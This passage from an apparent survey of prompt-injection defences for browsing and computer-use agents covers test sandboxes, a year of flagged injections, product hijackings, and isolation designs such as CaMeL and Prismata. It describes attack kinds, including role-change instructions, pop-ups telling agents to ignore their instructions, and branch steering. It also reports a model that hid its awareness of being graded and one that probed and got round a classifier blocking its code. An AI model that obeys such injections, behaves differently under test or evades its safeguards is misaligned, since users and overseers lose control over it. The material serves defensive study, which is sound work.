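A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the Chrome team tries to avoid this when it tests auto browse, the browser's agent. An obviously artificial address would reveal the test, so the agent opens the real address of a well-known site. The sandbox intercepts the connection and sends it to a local program, which returns a simulated copy of the site. The sandboxed browser accepts the security certificates that this program creates, so it shows no warning.

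A team of AI agents builds the copies. One writes a specification, for example for a shop with a working basket and checkout, another writes the code, and others inspect the result and send back faults to fix. Google can then plant injections at any step of a task, in text, images, the labels that browsers provide for screen readers, or the results of tools that a site offers to agents. Every run starts from the same clean state.

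The post covers the method, not detection rates. But the method suits a fair test of a classifier because the team can run the same task on the same site with and without an injection, and with and without the classifier. One experiment would measure misses, false alarms and interrupted tasks, though it would test only the injections the team thought to plant.

Models could have lower attack success rates in tests if they are more careful when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than earlier models, but analysis of its internal activity showed that it was sometimes aware of being graded without saying so. These findings come from a separate assessment, so the size of any effect on the injection results is unknown.

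### A year of flagged pages from Perplexity's agent

Records from a deployed agent avoid the problem of artificial websites. The pages studied in *BrowseSafe++* came from an agent that people used between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. Chen and colleagues kept every page that the agent's classifier, a language model, had flagged. They also kept up to 3,000 pages a day that matched any of 25 text patterns.

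| Stage | Pages |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | About 603,000 |
| Flagged pages and pattern matches together | 1,152,315 |
| Distinct pages after removing duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| Confirmed by at least four of six model votes | 58,036 |

The vote confirmed 5.3% of the distinct pages, but nearly half the candidates came from the patterns, so the classifier's own precision may differ. If the vote was right, at most 10.7% of the distinct pages that the classifier flagged contained a working injection. This limit assumes that the classifier had flagged every confirmed page and that all 59,358 duplicates were also among its flags, which gives 58,036 confirmed pages out of about 543,600. If flagged pages and pattern matches contained injections equally often, the classifier's precision was 5.3%, and if the pattern matches contained them more often, it was lower.

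The vote could miss real injections or confirm harmless pages. It confirmed all 7,297 known injections from an earlier benchmark, so it rarely misses attacks of that kind. It may well miss subtler ones if only one or two of the three models flag them and they fall short of four votes. GPT-5.5, one of the three models, flagged about a fifth of clean pages when used as a detector with a different prompt. If the vote wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless candidates, that would account for about 10,000 of the 58,036. People checked whether the page and the injection were plausible in about a tenth of the rewritten pages, but they didn't check the candidates that the vote had rejected.

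The voters also applied a narrower test than a cautious classifier might, looking for an instruction that actually tries to redirect an agent. A classifier could flag a news article that quotes an injection to warn readers about it, and the voters could then decide that the article isn't an injection. Whether that flag was a mistake depends on what the agent would have done with the quotation. Removing duplicates also changes what the figure measures. A harmless page that the agent read a thousand times counts once, although flagging it may have interrupted a thousand tasks.

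Low precision doesn't mean the classifier was bad. By the base-rate formula given earlier, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have 10% precision if about one page in 860 contained an injection. The real rate is unknown without the total number of pages the agent read, but the record does support the conclusion that most flags are likely to be false at real-world rates of attack.

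The classifier's miss rate cannot be calculated from these counts, because pages that neither the classifier nor the patterns picked out were not collected. But counting the confirmed injections that matched a pattern and that the classifier passed may give a minimum number of misses.

### Where injections appear, and how they change

After rewriting and further checks, 32,187 injections from live websites remained in the benchmark. News sites and blogs accounted for 36% of them, shared documents for 17% and forums for 15%. Marketplaces, where the rival's kettle review would appear, accounted for 3%, and only 69 injections were on checkout pages. A test made only of shop pages would therefore miss most of what this agent encountered. The low numbers for shopping pages don't mean that shopping is safe, because they depend on where users sent the agent and on what the filters recognised.

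Chen and colleagues also sorted the injections by goal, including the sixth (approximately) that came from the earlier benchmark. Of all the injections, 43% aimed to make the agent take an unauthorised action, 18% to make it send out private data, and 34% to disrupt the user's task. Blocking the page may also disrupt the task.

They also recorded when each distinct injection first appeared. The table shows the number of new combinations of attack type, position and goal by quarter, and the last column gives that number divided by the number of distinct injections.

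| Quarter | Distinct injections | New combinations | New combinations per 1,000 injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third (September only) | 1,573 | 202 | 128 |
| 2025, fourth | 13,500 | 279 | 21 |
| 2026, first | 4,281 | 42 | 10 |
| 2026, second | 7,437 | 72 | 10 |
| 2026, third (to 21 September) | 3,761 | 19 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues stress that new combinations keep appearing and that a benchmark fixed at one date would miss them. The last column suggests that new combinations are appearing more slowly. The first two rows are high mainly because the record had just begun, so almost every combination counted as new. By the third quarter of 2026, only about one distinct injection in 200 introduced a combination the team had never seen.

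A new combination isn't necessarily hard to detect, because it may be a familiar attack in a new place, such as a role-play instruction that moves from a forum post to a table cell. A familiar combination can also contain new wording that a detector misses. The mix of familiar attacks changes too. Instructions that assign the agent a new role grew from 21.4% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. This matters for a detector that handles some types worse than others, and recall on role instructions was among the figures that dropped most when pages were converted to Markdown.

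Because the injections are dated, a developer could train a detector on those from before a chosen date and measure its recall on later ones, quarter by quarter. This would measure how quickly the detector goes out of date more directly than counting combinations does.

### Failures in products

Single failures are weak evidence of overall failure rates, but they can reveal problems that averages hide. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher took control of Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page. The agent ran the attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was as designed.

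This rate is compatible with the system card, in which fewer than 1% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded in coding environments even without safeguards. The card's figure is an average over many attempts in 40 scenarios, while the researcher reported the best result for an attack he had developed. A product can have a low average and still be open to one attack that works most of the time. The researcher's rate also depends on the model, settings and safeguards in use, so it can't be read as a classifier's miss rate.

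Anthropic's reply suggests that a developer may regard a behaviour as intended when a researcher regards it as a hijacking. The two will then count different numbers of failures in the same product, which makes published incident counts hard to compare between companies. Demonstrations by researchers, such as this one and Brave's attack on Comet, also don't show how often criminals succeed against real users, who may never notice an attack.

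At Anthropic, a classifier that checks proposed code changes wrongly blocked one from an unfinished version of Opus 5. The model then ran the classifier itself, identified what had triggered the flag and found a way round it. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found attempts to get round classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's replies. The classifier was not an injection detector and no attacker was involved, but the incident shows that a false alarm on a harmless task can be enough to prompt an agent to evade a classifier. An agent that can run the classifier guarding it can revise its output by trial and error, as an outside attacker would, with faster feedback.

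## What isolation stops, and what it leaves to a classifier

Isolation, unlike a classifier, doesn't depend on recognising an injection. Developers can isolate an agent by restricting what it can reach, for example by running it on a machine that holds no personal files. They can also restrict what untrusted content can influence, so that the agent can use a fact from an online review but the review's text can't determine its next action.

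### Limits on what the agent can reach

Most ways of limiting an agent's reach are older than language models. The kettle buyer's agent could run in a sandbox, a virtual machine cut off from the user's own files. It could use a separate shop account that holds a £40 gift card instead of the user's bank card. The connecting program could block every site except the shop's and require the user's approval before submitting an order.

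Under these limits, an injection can't spend more than £40 or send a file that the machine doesn't hold. David C advises developers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A developer can work out what an attacker could do from the list of tools, without estimating a classifier's miss rate.

He also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that had read a stranger's review could do only what a stranger could do, such as post a comment. The rule is simple and safe, but it would stop the agent from buying the kettle for the user.

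Limiting what an agent can reach doesn't control what it does within those limits. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent confined to one shopping site can still send the user's data to a stranger through the site's reviews or direct messages. A user who reads a confirmation request could stop this, but Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, share Anthropic's worry about approval fatigue, in which users who get too many requests approve them without reading.

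### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known design for limiting the influence of untrusted content is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a repair shop's address in Anna's latest email and send the kettle's receipt there.

1. A planner, called the privileged model, receives the user's request and a list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: fetch Anna's latest email, extract an address from it, fetch the receipt, send the receipt to the address.
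2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a second language model, the quarantined model, which can't call tools. This model returns an address, and the interpreter stores it as a variable.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
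5. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the labels. A policy might let a receipt go to an address that came from an email but block a confidential contract.

If Anna's email contains an injected instruction to delete the inbox, the inbox isn't deleted, because the program has no line that deletes anything. An injection could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the repair shop's. The fixed program doesn't prevent that, so only a policy can.

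Foerster and colleagues call the first protection control-flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security concerns the values that go into those calls. It depends on policies that someone has to write by hand, and users differ in what they are willing to share. Another limitation, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), is that CaMeL can't express a task whose steps depend on untrusted data, such as "Do what Anna's email asks."

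Other designs make different compromises. Fides has the planner produce one step at a time and hides from it the values that tools return. *SPA* (2026) checks the whole plan for forbidden data flows before any tool runs, and never shows the planner a tool's result, even when a step fails.

A plan can release information legitimately, so a guarantee that nothing leaks would be too strict. If the user wants the agent to answer meeting requests, any sender can learn when the user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The agent fails if an injection makes it release a secret that the plan never releases, but not if the attacker learns only what an honest request would have revealed.

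### Why a screen agent is harder to isolate

An email tool takes a recipient, a subject and a body, so a policy can check where a message is going. A click takes only two coordinates, and the same click could buy a kettle, open an advertisement or reply to a review, depending on what is at that position. A defence therefore has to read the page to learn what a click would do, and the page contains the attacker's text. Villa and colleagues call this the web entanglement problem.

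A planner that never sees the screen also doesn't know where the purchase button is or whether a cookie notice covers it. An ordinary agent finds out by looking at a new screenshot after each action, but each screenshot gives an injection another chance to redirect it.

Foerster and colleagues have the planner write instructions for every situation it predicts before anything opens. A plan to buy the kettle might close a cookie notice if there is one, search for the kettle by name, try the shop's menu if the search finds nothing, and then click the purchase button. While the plan runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen and returns coordinates. Another call to a quarantined model compares the description with the expected result in the plan, and the interpreter follows the branch that matches the outcome of that comparison.

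Such plans are long. The average CaMeL plan had 213 lines of code and 40 branches on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo, the simulated email and banking tasks described earlier. About half of the steps in the OSWorld plans were fallbacks that didn't run.

The security claim is that nothing on the screen can add an action that the planner didn't write. This follows from the design and doesn't depend on recognising an injection. But it protects the user less when the action is a click than when it is an email, because a planned click at a false position can do something the user never wanted.

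### The cost in completed tasks

The paper's headline figure, that isolation retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, is based on the 109 automatically scored OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed as an ordinary agent. With isolation, it completed 62 of them (56.9%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt. Five attempts suit a benchmark that resets the computer each time, but a shopper would need some way to pick the successful attempt, and a failed one might already have ordered the wrong item. The 28.4% figure somewhat overstates the loss from isolation, because the ordinary agent would probably also fail some of the 109 tasks if it tried them again.

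Foerster and colleagues also report that isolation improved a small open model's success rate from 24.4% to 29.0%. The isolated agent had three attempts to reach the higher figure, and both figures include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. Without those 30, the isolated agent completed 51 of 339 tasks on its first attempt, compared with 60 for the ordinary agent.

Seip and colleagues found a larger loss when they tested the design on 36 OSWorld tasks with newer planners. The agent using the design completed 3 tasks, while the undefended agent completed 21. They used a different setup and a small subset, so the two studies don't give one reliable figure, but both show a large loss on a first attempt.

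The design needs fairly little computation, using 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on Fides used 29.6 times as many because it sends the planner the full history at every step.

### Manipulation within an approved plan

An attacker who can't add actions can still influence which branch the plan takes or where a click lands. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The approved plan contains a step to close such notices, so the vision model returns the advertisement's position and the click opens the attacker's site without any action outside the plan.

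They tested two checks against such attacks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second vision model to identify fake notices. The first stopped the fake notice in one type of advertisement but not in another. The second could not reliably separate fake notices from real ones, and an attack using altered pixels got past it even at a setting that raised many false alarms. Isolation had removed one class of attack, but the remaining class still had to be detected, and narrow checks missed some attacks while broader ones interfered with harmless tasks.

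### Prismata: permissions for each part of a page

In Prismata, a system by Villa and colleagues, the agent still sees the page, but a layer between the agent and the browser controls which parts the agent may read or use. Prismata treats the page as a tree, where each button sits at the end of a path of enclosing elements. It makes two separate judgements about each button and applies the stricter one.

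To decide whether the task needs a particular button, a language model receives only the user's task and the path to that button. A review elsewhere on the page isn't part of the input, so it can't affect the decision. To label each part of the page by its origin, such as the site's developer, a user, a marketplace seller or an advertiser, a model works down the page's tree from the top. When it labels a heading such as "Reviews", everything below inherits that label before the model reads any of it. Ordinary code then removes the content that the task doesn't need, makes other untrusted content read-only, and rejects any click on a forbidden element.

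Neither judgement is safe if the attacker's text lies on the path to a button and no heading or similar cue comes before it. Villa and colleagues looked for this arrangement among 90,408 instances of untrusted content on 5,664 real pages. Only 1,086 lay above something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no earlier cue. Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. That leaves 15 instances, or 0.017% of the total. This is a share of ordinary content. It doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed, because an attacker could look for one of the rare sites with the flaw and post there.

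The tests covered three kinds of pop-up on replicas of real websites, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content.

| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | User's task completed without Prismata | User's task completed with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
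| Claims the task is finished | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

Average attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without an attack, task success fell by 3.3 percentage points, so the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks. That drop is much smaller than the one for CaMeL's computer-use version, although it might be larger for a stronger agent that attempts harder tasks.

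Pop-ups are a favourable test for Prismata because it can remove all advertising when the task doesn't need it. On average, it removed or disabled 93.1% of the attacks. Some of the rest failed only because the agent ignored them, and a more persuasive injection might have worked. In a separate test of each kind, attackers who revised their pop-ups also failed on all 20 tasks, but zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

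The system reads only page text, so it doesn't protect against altered pixels. In a 20-task test, the extra requests raised model costs by about 47% with caching, and total request time was 2.5 times as long. Some of those requests can run in parallel, so the user's wait would grow by less.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes a stricter version of the same idea. Its model receives one page element at a time, so the text of a review can't affect the decision about the purchase button. This doesn't protect the log of earlier decisions or the choice of which part of the page to examine.

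### Masked screenshots

Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, extends isolation to screenshots. It first hides the content area of the screen, then reveals only the parts the site's operator controls, so the planner can see buttons but not reviews. A quarantined model reads the whole screen and passes values to the planner in hidden form.

The planner must get a hidden value endorsed before acting on it. Suppose the user wants a software package that prints coloured text, and a forum post names one. A component that hasn't seen the post uses trusted sources, such as the planner's own knowledge, to work out which package to expect. Ordinary code then compares the two names. The attacker can make this comparison fail but can't get a different package approved. Returning only short, typed values would not be enough, because a malicious package name has the same form as a genuine one.

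No attack succeeded against SA-CUA on 185 test tasks. On the 65 tasks adapted from *RedTeamCUA*, 38 to 46% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, depending on the model. SA-CUA completed 82 to 86% of the users' tasks in that set, compared with 95 to 98% for the undefended agent. On harmless OSWorld tasks, it completed 31 to 39%, compared with 58%.

Part of this loss comes from cautious masking. On 160 labelled screens, the system revealed no free text that an outsider could have written, but it also hid 62 to 77% of the trusted elements. The rest is harder to avoid. If a user asks for a laptop that meets some condition, often only the seller's description shows whether it does, and the system has no independent source to check. The system also doesn't protect confidentiality, so the agent could still reveal private information in a public post.

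### One review in four settings

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the reviews of several kettles and recommend one. The agent is logged in to the shop, which stores the user's home address and has a messaging feature. A rival seller can post an injection that makes the agent recommend his kettle, or one that makes it send him the address.

The figures in this example are assumed. Without a defence, the agent obeys each of the two injections in 100 of 1,000 runs. The classifier misses 20% of each, and the agent obeys those it misses as often as it would the rest. Isolation lets the agent read reviews but not send messages, and a mislabelled button defeats the isolation in 1% of attempts.

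| Defence | Runs in which the agent recommends the rival's kettle | Runs in which it sends the address |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Classifier only | 20 | 20 |
| Isolation only | 100 | 1 |
| Both | 20 | 0.2, if the two fail independently |

Isolation doesn't reduce the false recommendations, because the user asked the agent to read reviews and recommend a kettle. Villa and colleagues exclude fake reviews from their claims for this reason. If the user had named a particular kettle, isolation could have removed the reviews, and both injections would almost always have failed.

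If the user had also asked the agent to buy whatever it recommended, the false recommendation would cost the user money. Isolation would allow the purchase because it is a permitted action, and only a spending limit or a confirmation request would reduce the loss. Isolation therefore protects against actions outside the task, which include many but not all attacks that send data or money.

Using both layers also combines their losses of harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues' guarded agent lost about 7% of the harmless tasks it could otherwise complete, and Villa and colleagues' lost about 11%. If those losses were independent, an agent with both layers would lose 1 − 0.93 × 0.89, or about 17%.

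### When miss rates multiply

The 0.2 in the table comes from multiplying the two miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule, which is that the chance of an attack passing every layer is the product of their miss rates if the layers fail independently. Without that condition, the chance of passing two layers is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

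If every injection that exploits a mislabelled button also gets past the classifier, the second factor is 1 instead of 0.2. The address would then leak in 1 run of 1,000, the same rate as with isolation alone.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap for checks that examine an agent's proposed actions. Yang compared language models acting as judges with a set of 174 text-matching rules on 560 dangerous actions, such as pushing a password to a public repository.

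| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

One judge missed 59 actions, and these were the cases where the user needed the second judge. The second judge missed 29 of them (49%). The rules missed 7 (12%), which is close to their usual miss rate.

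Yang says seven joint misses are too few to prove independence. The test also used prepared actions that nobody had revised to get past both checks. Independence alone doesn't make a layer useful. The rules missed 53% of actions from cloud computing and similar areas, which they weren't written for. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but a stack of three judges plus the rules let through exactly the same cases as before, because the judges had already caught everything the new rules found. A developer therefore has to test the layers together, since their separate scores don't show what each one adds.

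Testing safeguards together also means giving them the same attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes attacking each safeguard separately from sending one prompt through all of them, as happens in a deployed product. An attacker who revises an injection looks for wording that gets past every safeguard, so multiplying miss rates from fixed attacks doesn't give a safe upper limit on the combined miss rate.

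A classifier and an isolation layer may miss fewer of the same attacks than two classifiers would, because a classifier's errors depend largely on wording, whereas CaMeL blocks an unplanned action however the attacker words the request. The argument is weaker for Prismata, whose labels come from language models that an attacker's text can sometimes reach. Neither Yang nor Villa and colleagues measured how often a classifier and an isolation layer miss the same attack.

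### Design limits or stacked layers

Some researchers hold that only limits in the design give security. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that the basic flaw is planning while reading untrusted content, which hardened models and runtime monitors don't fix. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues for blocking the effects that an injection seeks, so that its persuasiveness no longer matters. The best evidence for this view is that a detector that caught nearly all the original injections mostly just delayed attackers who revised them, whereas a plan with no step for sending messages stays equally safe however many times they try. But such a guarantee covers only what the designers specified, which leaves out branch steering and false recommendations.

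The major AI companies have increasingly converged on layered safeguards across the model, the application and monitoring, according to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for layering AI safety techniques in general, on the grounds that no single one is safe enough by itself.

The best argument for this position is that strict isolation makes agents less useful. Seip and colleagues, who favour isolation, also ran ten of their hardest attacks against Claude models with Anthropic's default classifiers. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two phishing emails from senders who imitated a colleague. Many users would choose the Opus 5 result over an agent that completes a third of ordinary desktop tasks. However, the true attack success rate against Opus 5 could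 still be as high as 26% after ten failed attempts, and nobody revised these attacks against it.

The type of layer also matters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well different defences kept a model from leaking secrets. A filter on the model's output stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. A stack of defences that all relied on the model's own behaviour still leaked, although its worst leak was far less severe than the worst leak from any one of them alone. The result favours a check outside the model, but a secret that the developer knows in advance is probably much easier to filter than every harmful action a web agent might take.

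Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks require untrusted content to decide the next step. Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer-use tasks depend on such content less than they appear to, because a planner can plan for most situations in advance. Villa and colleagues write that every web browsing task depends on it. The two groups are partly describing different kinds of dependence. A planner may be able to include clicking the purchase button in its plan before the page loads, but something still has to read the page to find the button. The low completion rates on first attempts suggest that planners can't yet plan for enough situations. Strict isolation looks worth its drawbacks for a task with predictable steps and high stakes, such as paying a known supplier, but it would remove much of what the user wants from a product comparison.

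Official UK advice from David C puts design first and recommends hard limits that work without a language model. He says marking untrusted text as data can make an attack harder, but warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Liu tested detectors and reached a compatible conclusion, that a detector is a filter to combine with system-level defences and can't replace them.

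### What a classifier adds under isolation

A classifier can catch some attacks that use only permitted actions. When the agent has to read reviews, isolation leaves the rival's instruction in view, but the classifier might remove it. The classifier helps most with explicit instructions. In the tests on recorded text, detectors missed nearly all passages that mislead without instructing, so a false claim about the kettle would probably get past both layers.

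A classifier can also record attacks that isolation makes harmless. When CaMeL ignores an instruction to delete the inbox, the list of tool calls doesn't show that anyone tried. A classifier's log can identify the page and the wording, which lets the developer warn the site or collect examples for retraining. David C recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs as well as its tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and failed calls can reveal an attack early. A false alarm in a log wastes an analyst's time but doesn't interrupt the user. Most flags are likely to be false when attacks are rare, so the analyst could start with cases where the agent attempted a forbidden action after reading a flagged page.

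Finally, a classifier can determine when the user must confirm an action. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 harmless purchases and reads five pages before each one. If users must confirm every purchase, they get 1,000 requests. Suppose instead that they must confirm a purchase only when the classifier has flagged at least one of the five pages. If the classifier has a false-positive rate of 1% per page and its errors are independent, the chance of a request is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, for each purchase. Users then get about 49 requests and are more likely to read them.

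However, when the classifier misses an injection, the agent makes the purchase without asking the user. At 80% recall, this happens in one of every five attacked purchases. A developer could limit the loss by having the agent always ask above a certain amount and using the classifier only for smaller purchases. The confirmation request should also show the flagged passage beside the order, because a user who sees only the product name may not realise that someone else chose it.
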